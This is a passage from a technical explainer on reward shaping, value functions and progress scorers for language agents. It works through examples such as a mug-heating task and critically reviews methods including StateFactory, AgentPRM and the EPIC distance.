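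*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests whether shaping preserves behaviour in practice. The agent has to identify a hidden target and can call tools that give noisy evidence. It earns a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty for each call. The task is small enough that the best policy can be computed exactly.

Small transformers trained only on the final outcome behaved most like the best policy. Those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that values each tool call only for its effect on the next answer. Those trained with a potential-based reward also behaved most like the best policy, even though they received feedback at every step.

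Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each action received for progress at later steps. With no credit for later progress, the agents followed the short-sighted rule. As the credit factor rose from 0.5 to 0.7, their choices shifted toward the best policy, and between 0.90 and 0.95 the reward stopped favouring wrong actions in any of the test situations. This supports the paper's criterion that step rewards are safe if every action that maximizes their total also maximizes the expected outcome.

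The researchers also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and found the same contrast between outcome and short-sighted rewards. They did not test the potential-based reward on that model, so the evidence that shaping preserves behaviour comes from the small transformers.

Some designers avoid step rewards altogether. In *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026), a controller decides whether a language agent should next retrieve information, call a tool, check its work, revise it or submit it. The paper proves that rewarding useful habits such as checking can change the best policy. For example, suppose submitting at once succeeds 90% of the time, and an unnecessary check uses up the budget and lowers this to 85%. A bonus of 0.1 for checking gives the worse option a higher score, 0.95 compared with 0.90.

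Yi and Song prove that potential-based rewards would be safe here, but they train their controller only on the final score. It raised final quality by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted customer-service benchmark and 13.2 on an adapted database benchmark, though each test had only 20 held-out tasks. Even so, the gains show that a controller can learn when to check its work without a reward for checking.

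### Advantages are safe step rewards, but Q-values are not

Any potential is safe, but some are more useful than others. Suppose the potential is V\* itself. The expected reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) = A\*(s,a),

which is the advantage under the optimal policy. The best action in every state earns 0 on average, and any worse action earns less than 0. All long-term consequences now appear in the immediate reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose correctly.

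The same calculation works for the value function of any policy μ. If the potential is the error-prone agent's value function in the mug task, the reward for each step is exactly the advantage worked out earlier, such as +0.073 for taking the cold mug to the microwave.

Jia and colleagues prove the general result for tasks without a discount. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, then the expected sum of μ's advantages under π is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the original reward. This holds even if μ is a bad policy. The result is useful because designers usually can't obtain V\*, but they can estimate μ's advantages by having μ finish the task many times from a given step.

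Q-values don't have this property, although training methods for language models often use them as step rewards. Jia and colleagues use a two-step task to show the problem. The agent first chooses between two rooms, for no reward, and then takes one of two actions. In the left room the actions earn 1 and 0, and in the right room they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go left and earn 1. The reference policy μ goes left but would take the worse action in either room.

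| Plan | True reward | Total of μ's Q-values | Total of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, the agent goes right and loses a third of the available reward. The Q-value for going right already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn there, and the agent receives that 1/2 again in the Q-value of its second action. Using the advantage as the reward avoids this double counting because it subtracts what the agent could already expect on entering the room.

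The example also shows a limit of using advantages. At the first step, going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has an advantage of 0, so an agent that considered only its next reward would wrongly go right. An agent that maximizes the total of the advantages over the whole episode will choose correctly even if they come from a weak policy. An agent that looks only one step ahead is guaranteed to choose correctly only if they come from an optimal policy.

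In practice the advantages are estimates, and here the fourth premise of the replacement argument returns in mathematical form. Jia and colleagues bound the loss from using an estimate. If the training algorithm finds the best policy for the estimated rewards, that policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

2H√C · ε.

H is again the number of steps, and ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate on the data used to check it. C is the coverage ratio from Jia and colleagues' bound for learning from total rewards, but here it takes its largest value over all policies. For a ten-step task with an error of 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.4 if C is 4. If C is 25, the maximum loss is 1.0, which is no guarantee when the return lies between 0 and 1. So an estimate can be accurate on average and still be useless in states that the data rarely include.

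Replacing the final reward with an estimated advantage can change which policy is best. A wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged because its errors cancel along every episode. Errors in an estimated advantage generally don't cancel, because the estimate no longer has to be the difference between two values of the same function.

### Moving gradually from the score to the outcome

Potential-based shaping protects the best policy, but it doesn't shorten the task. The learner still has to consider rewards many steps away, even if the potential is so good that one step would do. Cheng and colleagues address this with heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. A heuristic h is a guess at V\*, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent relies on it. The agent trains on a new reward and a new discount:

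r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]

γ̃ = λγ

At λ = 1, the heuristic has no effect and the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, the discount is zero, so the agent uses one-step scoring, judging each action only by its immediate reward and the heuristic score of the next state. In between, the agent relies partly on the heuristic and partly on rewards it expects to collect itself.

For example, suppose the agent is at the microwave with a cold mug, no action fails, and the discount is 0.95. The scorer ignores temperature. It gives a score of 0.7 when the agent is at the microwave with the mug and 0.9 when the agent is at the cabinet with it. The correct action is to heat the mug. The table gives the best total the agent can achieve after each choice.

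| λ | Heat the mug | Go to the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

At λ = 0 and 0.5, the agent takes the cold mug to the cabinet. At 0.5, its best plan is then to wait there forever and keep collecting the score. From about λ = 0.62, the final reward outweighs the scorer's error. An accurate scorer would have led to the right answer at every λ.

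Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's loss relative to the best policy splits into two parts. One is the loss from solving the new task imperfectly, which is easier to reduce when λ is small because the agent has less of the future to consider. The other is the bias from solving the new task instead of the original one, which is zero when λ = 1 or when the heuristic equals V\*. The method therefore starts with a lower λ and raises it as the agent gains experience, so an imperfect heuristic guides early learning without determining the final policy.

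In experiments on simulated robots, the method learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, though the gain was small in one task. In a reaching task with a sparse reward and a heuristic based on distance to the target, it quickly reached optimal performance, while the ordinary algorithm and potential-based shaping both struggled. Shaping preserves the best policy in theory, but it can make that policy harder to learn, and here it did even worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the change in reward scale, to which their learning algorithm is sensitive, and partly to the fact that shaping leaves the horizon unchanged.

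Another test on a hopping robot supports the second explanation. The best setting kept λ close to 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98, even though a higher λ brings the task closer to the original. These were physical control tasks with numerical states, so they don't show how well the method would work with scores from a language model.

Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic heuristics, which never overestimate V\*, because their analysis indicates that such heuristics make the least harmful errors. Their more precise condition is that a state's score should never exceed the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next score available from that state. The temperature-blind scorer violates this condition when the agent is at the cabinet with a cold mug. If the agent can only wait or return to the microwave, waiting offers 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is less than the state's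 score of 0.9. With the microwave still at 0.7, the scorer would have to rate this state no higher than 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 to satisfy the condition. Heating would then look better than going to the cabinet even at λ = 0, although the scorer would still underestimate how close the agent is to finishing.

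## Scoring progress by comparing the current state with the goal

The temperature-blind scorer failed because it compared only part of the state with the goal. A natural remedy is to describe both more fully and measure how similar the descriptions are. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried a simple version with images, using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the meanings are similar. The reward was the similarity between the embeddings of a picture of a simulated humanoid robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot succeeded 100% of the time on five of eight poses and 64% on a sixth, but 0% on standing on one leg and on crossing its arms.

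A single similarity score for the whole state doesn't show which details match the goal. In a kitchen with dozens of objects, heating the mug changes only one detail.

### StateFactory

Shen and colleagues' method, StateFactory, splits the state and the goal into objects and attributes before comparing them. After each observation, a prompted language model produces both descriptions. The method needs no training on the task.

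The state description lists objects, each with an identity such as "mug 1" and attributes such as its location. The model must cite the words in the observation that support each entry, and it must not copy anything from the goal. Objects out of sight keep their last known attributes. Another prompt removes anything irrelevant to the task.

The goal description uses the same format. "Put a hot mug in cabinet" becomes a mug with two attributes, hot and in the cabinet. The model reinterprets the goal at every step, but the prompt allows only two kinds of change. Once the agent has found a particular mug, "mug" becomes "mug 1". If the task states an order, such as "first do A, then do B", the model may add the goal for B after A is complete. It must not delete a goal that the agent has met or add a step that the task doesn't mention, so the microwave never appears in the goal.

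The rest is arithmetic. Let sim be the similarity between the embeddings of two short texts. For an object k in the goal and an object i in the state, the method calculates

ψ(k,i) = average of sim(goal value, state value) over the goal's attributes for k

match(k) = maxᵢ sim(identity of k, identity of i) × ψ(k,i)

score = average of match(k) over all objects in the goal

The multiplication keeps the wrong object from scoring well. A hot potato in the cabinet might fit both attributes, but its identity is unlike a mug's, so the product stays low.

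When StateFactory guides an agent, the reward for an action is the gain between steps:

gain = score(next state) − score(current state) − λ · (1 if the action is repetitive, otherwise 0)

Without the repetition penalty, this is the shaping term from the previous section with a discount of 1. The current score is the same for every candidate action, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, but it does show whether an action makes progress.

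In the mug task, suppose the agent has found mug 1, the mug specified in the goal, so the identity similarity is 1. Suppose also that "in the cabinet" has a similarity of 0.4 to any other location. ALFWorld doesn't report that a mug is cold, so the state has no temperature until the agent heats the mug. StateFactory compares each goal attribute with the state attribute whose name is most similar, so before then it compares "hot" with the mug's location. Suppose that similarity is 0.2.

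| Action | Mug afterwards | Similarity to "hot" | Similarity to "in the cabinet" | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Not yet seen | – | – | 0 | – |
| Go to the countertop | On the countertop | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Take the mug | In hand | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Go to the microwave | In hand | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Heat the mug | In hand, hot | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Go to the cabinet | In hand, hot | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
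| Put the mug in | In the cabinet, hot | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

Three of the six correct actions don't raise the score, because they only prepare for changes that the goal mentions. Real embeddings would produce less regular numbers, but a true value function would rise at all six steps. The score also gives the same 0.3 for putting the mug in the cabinet whether or not the mug is hot.

### A critic trained on the order of steps

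A model can also learn to judge progress from examples. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on about 180,000 videos, mostly of people carrying out practical tasks. Given a goal, it describes the intended final state, then alternates actions with descriptions of how each one changes the world. A separate one-billion-parameter model, the critic, takes the goal and a sequence of steps and returns a score, which is low when the sequence makes meaningful progress.

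Training the critic requires no human progress scores. It starts from a partial sequence of steps from a real task, called the base, and compares it with three altered versions:

- A good continuation adds the next steps of the same task and should cost less than the base.
- A distractor continuation adds steps from an unrelated task and should cost more.
- A shuffled version puts the base's own steps in random order and should also cost more.

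For each pair, let C₊ be the cost of the better sequence and C₋ the cost of the worse one. Training minimizes

max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)² + 0.01(C₊² + C₋²).

The minus sign before the first term in the printed formula is presumably a misprint, since it would reward wrong rankings. The first term is zero only if the better sequence's cost is lower by at least 1. If the base has a cost of 2.0 and the good continuation has a cost of 1.5, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the penalty is (1 + 1.5 − 2.0)² = 0.25. The second term keeps the costs from drifting far from zero.

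The planner uses the critic to compare whole action sequences. The world model predicts the effects of each sequence, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost.

The altered sequences teach the critic which steps belong to a task and what order they go in. None of them leaves out a necessary step or includes an action that fails. A plan that takes the mug to the cabinet without heating it contains only relevant steps in a sensible order, so these examples do little to train the critic to reject it.

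Chen and colleagues tested whether the critic could detect when a task was finished. They added irrelevant steps to the end of a sequence that achieves a goal, then checked whether the cost was lowest exactly where the real task ended. On data like that used in training, the critic's accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 67.3% for the best general-purpose similarity model and 8.8% for chance. On an unfamiliar collection of plans, its accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 49.3% for the best similarity model, which is eight times as large, and 12.1% for chance.

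The unfamiliar plans list only actions, not state changes, which may explain part of the drop. But when Chen and colleagues removed the state changes from the familiar data, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. The loss was larger for videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, which were missing from the critic's training data. On one such set, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 64.0%. State descriptions therefore seem to matter most when the task is unfamiliar.

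Human comparisons show that the critic's ranking is useful for planning. Five annotators compared plans from several sources in 550 pairings. The world model's plans earned a rating of 1261 when the planner picked the plan the critic ranked best out of 20, and 992 in the comparison condition. This gap means that the top-ranked plan would win about 82% of direct comparisons. Chen and colleagues present the difference as the benefit of searching over writing a plan directly. However, their description of the experiment indicates that the comparison condition picked the plan the critic ranked worst, which would exaggerate the benefit.

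### Asking a language model for a number

The simplest method is to give a language model the goal and the history and ask how far the agent has got. Shen and colleagues prompt the model to act as an expert in evaluating task progress and return a whole number from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a score from 0 to 1. The model writes an analysis before the number in one version of the prompt and answers immediately in another.

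This prompted judge has an advantage over StateFactory because it can use all of the model's knowledge about the task. It may score picking up the mug and walking to the microwave as progress, even though neither makes the state look more like the goal. It also needs only one call per step. Its weakness is that scores such as 40 or 60 have no fixed meaning. Shen and colleagues found that its scores were volatile and took only a few discrete values, whereas embedding similarities vary continuously.

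*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines progress as the share of written subgoals an agent has met, with a judge deciding separately on each one. With the six subgoals of the mug task, an agent that had just reached the microwave would score 3/6 = 0.5. Such a score is easier to check, but somebody has to write the subgoals for every task.

### Measuring the error

To compare these methods, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called RewardPrediction. It contains 2,454 runs from five text environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (school science experiments), WebShop (online shopping), BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) and TextWorld (adventure games with puzzles). Half the runs come from experts, with a few random steps added before or after. Each expert run is paired with one in which an agent acts at random on the same task. Every step is labeled with its true progress, which in most domains is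 the fraction of steps completed (t/T) for an expert run and 0 throughout a random run.

The error measure is the EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

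where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the terms in the brackets cancel it. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance.

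Rocamonde and colleagues show that when a reward depends only on the state reached, C(R) is R(s′) minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so RewardPrediction skips the first step and correlates the raw scores with the labels. In the mug table, the scores after the six actions are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, and the labels rise evenly from 1/6 to 1. Their correlation is 0.92, so the distance is 0.19.

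A small distance comes with a guarantee in theory. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent which optimizes the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

of the true return. ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K is a coverage ratio like C in Jia and colleagues' bounds, so it is at least 1. For a reward that rises evenly from 0 to 1, ‖R‖₂ is at least about 0.58. A distance of 0.3 then gives a bound more than 2.7 times the highest possible return, which guarantees nothing.

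The bound also applies only to policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) consider a broader worst case that includes partly trained policies, and show that EPIC distance gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss. They also point out that a reward function that is accurate on a test set may not stay accurate when a policy is optimized for it, which is the problem behind the fourth premise of the replacement argument.

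### How the scorers compare

The table shows the errors that Shen and colleagues report. StateFactory and the prompted judge both use gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, at medium reasoning effort. The step counter assigns t/T to every run, whatever happens in it. The last row shows a smaller language model trained on runs from all five domains.

| Scorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
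|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| Prompted judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| Step counter | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| World-model critic | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| Trained on all domains | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |

StateFactory's overall error is 8% lower than the judge's, but the judge has the lower error in TextWorld and BlocksWorld. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because TextWorld tasks resemble checklists and BlocksWorld suits reasoning backward from the goal. BlocksWorld is also hard for any method based on similarity. In one of its tasks, the blocks start as red on orange on blue, and the goal is red on blue on orange. The expert takes the pile apart in the first four of its eight actions. The label is then 0.50, although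 none of the required blocks is yet on top of another.

The overall ranking also depends on the language model. At low reasoning effort, StateFactory's error with gpt-oss-20b rises to 0.36, while the judge's stays at 0.324. With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory's error is 0.58, which is worse than counting steps, while the judge's is 0.349 when the model reasons first and 0.424 when it doesn't. StateFactory needs a model that can reliably carry out several extraction tasks at every step. With a weaker model, asking directly for a number works better.

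Splitting the state into attributes helps with a capable model. StateFactory's error is 0.57 when it compares raw observations with the goal, 0.43 with a filtered list of sentences, 0.35 with sentences grouped by object, and 0.30 with separate attributes. Shen and colleagues explain the last improvement with the phrase "blue mug on the table", where the colour makes a change in location harder to detect. Goal interpretation is a smaller source of error, since giving StateFactory the expert's actual final state as the goal lowers the error only from 0.30 to 0.28.

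The error also depends on the embedding model. Four models gave errors between 0.30 and 0.33, and a fifth gave 0.45. The fifth model did worst on a separate test of whether a model places a description closer to its paraphrase than to a different or contradictory statement.

The world-model critic did worse than an uncorrelated scorer would. Its result of 0.896 in TextWorld corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6, so its estimates tended to fall as the expert advanced. The comparison with the other scorers is uneven because the critic is about a twentieth the size of their language model and learned mostly from descriptions of videos. Still, the result suggests that the drop in goal detection on unfamiliar plans was not an isolated problem.

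Scorers trained on a single domain show the same weakness. For each domain, Shen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 35,000 pairs of runs, with the better run of each pair marked. Such a model is usually accurate in its own domain, with an error of 0.212 in ALFWorld and 0.203 in TextWorld. In other domains the average error is about 0.60, again worse than counting steps. Shen and colleagues report that the error rises by 138% on average in new domains, though their table gives a rise of 109% or 132%, depending on how one averages.

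Training on all five domains gives the lowest overall error, 0.282, but then none of the test domains is new. The case for StateFactory and the prompted judge is therefore strongest when a task has no training data.

### What the benchmark's labels assume

These errors are only as meaningful as the labels, which assume that an expert makes equal progress at every step. ScienceWorld is an exception because it has its own detailed score, and an example from Shen and colleagues shows how uneven progress can be. The task is to find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. The score jumps from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, then stays at 0.75 for six steps while the agent carries the wolf through the building. Labels that rose evenly over the same 13 steps would be at an EPIC distance of 0.23 from this score, much larger than the 0.025 separating StateFactory from the prompted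 judge.

The labels also rest on the assumption that random play makes no progress. Shen and colleagues enforce this by discarding any random run that matches part of an expert's run, but the random run they print for the wolf task still earns 0.08 for opening a door. Random play can also be useful without resembling an expert's run. For example, it can show that a drawer is empty, which can help an agent that, unlike the expert, doesn't know where the mug is.

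A larger problem is that every run is either expert or random. In most domains, a scorer could do well just by telling the two apart. The published formula calculates a correlation within each run, which is undefined for most random runs because their labels are all zero. The results fit joining each expert run to its random partner before calculating the correlation. That way, the step counter would score 0.547 on a pair of six-step runs, close to the reported 0.540.

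A scorer that gave 1 at every step of the expert run and 0 at every step of the random one would have an error of 0.297 on the same pair of runs, the same as StateFactory's overall error. Yet its scores wouldn't show how far the expert had got, so they couldn't help an agent choose between steps. StateFactory doesn't work this way, and no scorer could identify an expert with certainty from the first step. But if the runs are joined like this, an error near 0.3 is weak evidence that a scorer can track progress step by step.

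A planner has to compare actions that all look reasonable, such as heating the mug and taking it straight to the cabinet. Testing how well it does this requires runs in which a competent agent gets some steps right and others wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) provides human labels for each step of such runs, using agents that operate a computer. Annotators mark which subgoals each step targets, whether those subgoals are feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes them. The benchmark then tests how well language-model judges reproduce these labels.

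### Whether better scores make better agents

Shen and colleagues also tested StateFactory inside an agent. Their baseline is ReAct, a common design in which a language model writes out a thought before each action. In the modified agent, the language model first selects three promising actions, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory predicts the state after each action and calculates the gain. The language model then receives the gains and chooses an action.

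| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% |

These are large improvements, especially in ALFWorld, but the score isn't the only difference between the agents. The prompt that selects the candidate actions also tells the model to avoid loops and actions that have already failed. In ScienceWorld, it warns that focusing on the wrong object costs 100 points, a warning missing from the baseline's prompt. The gain itself includes a penalty for repetition. Testing an agent with these additions but no similarity score would show how much the score contributes. Replacing StateFactory with the prompted judge would show whether StateFactory's lower error on the benchmark matters in practice. Shen and colleagues report neither comparison.

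The evidence for tree search is a single successful run in which the agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. StateFactory scores the states that a world model predicts, and the search uses those scores in place of a final reward. The agent gains 0.29 at its first step, when it sees the CD, and later gains 0.22 for turning on the lamp. It then gains 0.31 for returning to the desk where the CD is, although this changes neither the CD nor the lamp. It picks up the CD only at step 12 and finishes at step 13. The run shows that the world model, scores and search can work together, but without a success rate or a comparison, it doesn't show that the scores improve the search.

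## Learning values from how episodes end

A score that compares the state with the goal doesn't show whether the agent can still reach the goal. Suppose the agent is standing in front of the cabinet with a hot mug, but the door no longer opens because the agent pulled off the handle on an earlier visit. The goal mentions the mug but not the handle, so a score like the one in the StateFactory example would still be 0.7, even though the chance of success is zero. A cold mug on the countertop of an undamaged kitchen scores only 0.3, yet the error-prone agent from the first section would finish the task from there 59% of the time.

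In the StateFactory example, preparatory steps such as taking the mug earned no credit, and scoring states by their similarity to the goal can even penalize such steps. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that must log in before it can post a comment. The login page looks less like the goal than the page the agent is leaving, but going there makes success more likely.

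The alternative is to record the outcomes of many episodes and learn from them the chance of success in each state. This estimates the value function itself and does not require a description of what a nearly finished task looks like. It also credits whatever led to success, including methods the designers would reject. A later section discusses this objection.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the usual training, he explained, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before it produces a solution, and it is then trained on all of them using a single grade. A value function can provide a signal sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Similarly,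 a model that finds an approach unpromising after a thousand steps could learn at once not to start down that path.

Patel raised a doubt from the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, that there may be too many possible paths to learn what a half-finished attempt is worth, especially in coding, where a model can have a wrong idea and then go back and fix it. Sutskever replied that this might be difficult but was within reach of deep learning, though he was stating an expectation rather than a result. He also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly.

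### From outcomes to labels

Training a value model requires a label for each recorded state. Monte Carlo labelling runs the policy from that state to the end, ideally many times, and uses the average outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) labelling doesn't wait for the end. It moves the estimate for each state a little toward the estimate for the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size. At the last step there is no next state, so the estimate moves toward the reward alone.

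Suppose a household agent has recorded ten episodes. It took a mug from the countertop in nine and from the sink in one. All ten episodes then passed through the same state, with the agent at the cabinet holding a hot mug. Eight of the nine countertop episodes succeeded, and the sink episode failed. The table shows the undiscounted values, with TD repeated over the same data until its estimates converge.

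| State | Episodes | Successes | Monte Carlo value | TD value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the mug from the sink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Holding the mug from the countertop | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| At the cabinet with a hot mug | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Monte Carlo labelling gives the sink mug a value of 0 because of one failure. TD labelling also uses the other nine episodes, since they passed through the same state at the cabinet. If the estimate for the sink mug starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first update raises it to 0.08, the second raises it to 0.152, and later updates move it closer to 0.80.

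The TD value is correct here if the state at the cabinet is the same in every episode. If the sink mug has a crack and the description leaves that out, the Monte Carlo value of 0 may be closer to the truth. In general, Monte Carlo labels are noisy when there are few episodes, while TD labels make better use of the data but pass errors in one estimate back to earlier states.

Language-model researchers often use a cruder Monte Carlo label. In the version Xi and colleagues tested, the policy makes 16 attempts from a given step, and the label is 1 if any of them succeeds. A step from which the policy succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of being labeled 1 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). At a 30% success rate, the chance rises to 99.7%. The label therefore shows roughly whether success is possible, but it can hardly distinguish a 30% success rate from a 90% one.

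### Actions that nobody can replay

In mathematics, making 16 attempts from the middle of a solution is easy, because the model only needs to reread the partial solution. With an agent, the environment also has to return to its state at that step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is often impossible, because an agent can't unsend an email or restore a file it has permanently deleted. Even in a simulator that can save its state, labelling a ten-step episode this way takes 160 additional runs.

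TD labelling uses complete episodes, so it doesn't require restoring a state from the middle of one. It still needs enough episodes to learn from, and Xi and colleagues ran 16 for each task. That is easy in a simulated shop but not in a real mailbox, where the first episode may change the mailbox before the second begins.

### A value belongs to a policy

Like the values in the mug task, these labels depend on the agent, because they predict what the policy that produced the episodes would achieve. Suppose an agent has to rename 200 files and can either write a script or rename them one at a time.

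| Choice | Weak agent succeeds | Strong agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script | 20% | 95% |
| Rename by hand | 60% | 80% |

A value function learned from the weak agent's episodes will rate renaming by hand above writing a script, which is correct for the weak agent. If the strong agent follows that ranking, it will succeed 80% of the time instead of 95%. More data from the weak agent would only reinforce the ranking, which is wrong for the strong agent.

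The same problem arises when the agent improves during training, because old labels reflect what an earlier version could do. Designers can reduce it by collecting new episodes from the agent they want to guide. Search causes a smaller version of the problem, because an agent that picks the best of several proposals will usually succeed more often than the policy that produced the labels, and so more often than forecast.

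### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues built AgentPRM, a process reward model that scores each action by its Q-value, the probability that the policy will succeed after taking it. They call this probability the action's promise. They also train the model to predict progress, the change in promise from one action to the next. When the environment responds predictably and gives no reward before the end, this change equals the advantage.

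Let M be the model's score and Q̂ the label. For each step t, training minimizes

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²,

with β set to 1. Xi and colleagues argue that promise alone can miss the importance of steps such as logging in. But an accurate Q-value already rates logging in highly, because it makes success more likely. A model with perfect Q-values would reduce both terms to zero, so the second term matters only because real models make errors.

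For example, suppose the labels for three consecutive steps are 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81. A model that predicts 0.76, 0.83 and 0.91 is 0.1 too high each time, but its predicted progress between steps is exactly right. A model that predicts 0.76, 0.63 and 0.91 is also off by 0.1 each time, but it predicts a drop at the second step, where the label rises. The promise term penalizes both models equally, while the progress term penalizes only the second, which would mislead a planner comparing neighbouring steps.

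The labels come from generalized advantage estimation, which blends TD with the final outcome. With no discount and n steps left after the current one, the label works out as

Q̂ₜ = (1 − λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λⁿ⁻¹Mₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + λⁿR,

where R is the outcome. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If the model's current scores for two steps are 0.6 and 0.4 and the third step ends in success, the first label is 0.03 + 0.019 + 0.9025 = 0.95. In WebShop, where they allowed at most six steps, the outcome makes up at least 77% of every label. These labels are therefore much closer to single-episode Monte Carlo labels than the name "TD-based" suggests.

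AgentPRM guided a beam search that kept eight partial episodes and considered eight actions for each. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, BabyAI (navigation in a grid world) and TextCraft (crafting items from recipes). BabyAI results are average rewards out of 100, and the others are success rates. The outcome model learned only to judge whole episodes, and the promise-only model learned from labels that gave every step its episode's final reward.

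| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise-only model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM outperforms the other scorers by a large margin in WebShop and TextCraft, but its advantage over the promise-only model in BabyAI is negligible. Each test had 100 tasks or fewer. Removing the progress term lowered performance, which supports including it even though perfect Q-values would make it redundant. The search has to keep several copies of the environment running in different states, so it is no easier to use with irreversible actions than Monte Carlo labelling is.

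AgentPRM's labels also did better than the any-success Monte Carlo labels, which took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) to collect. With the same beam search, the success rate on WebShop was 76.0% with AgentPRM's labels and 70.5% with the Monte Carlo labels. Averaging the 16 outcomes would have tested Monte Carlo labelling more fairly, since the any-success rule discards most of the information in them.

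Xi and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning was more stable with AgentPRM than with other reward models. However, they used only its score for the final step as the reward for the whole episode, so the result supports using AgentPRM to score outcomes but is not evidence for dense rewards.

In a reproduction, Oh and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They trained an AgentPRM for a 7-billion-parameter agent in WebShop and used it to choose among eight finished attempts at each of 100 tasks. The chosen attempts succeeded on 33% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% across all the attempts and 45% if the best attempt were always chosen. The agent, training details and use of the scores all differed from the original, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the gain depends heavily on the setup.

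### Step scores from a trained model and its reference

Oh and colleagues propose avoiding labelling altogether. Developers already train many language models by reinforcement learning, usually with a limit on how far the model can drift from a reference model, such as its version before this training. The trained model has therefore learned from many rewards which actions work. Oh and colleagues recover this information by comparing the probabilities that the two models give each action, and call the result the progress advantage.

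The argument starts from the usual training objective, which is the total reward minus a penalty of β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] for each action. In each state, the policy that maximizes this objective is

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

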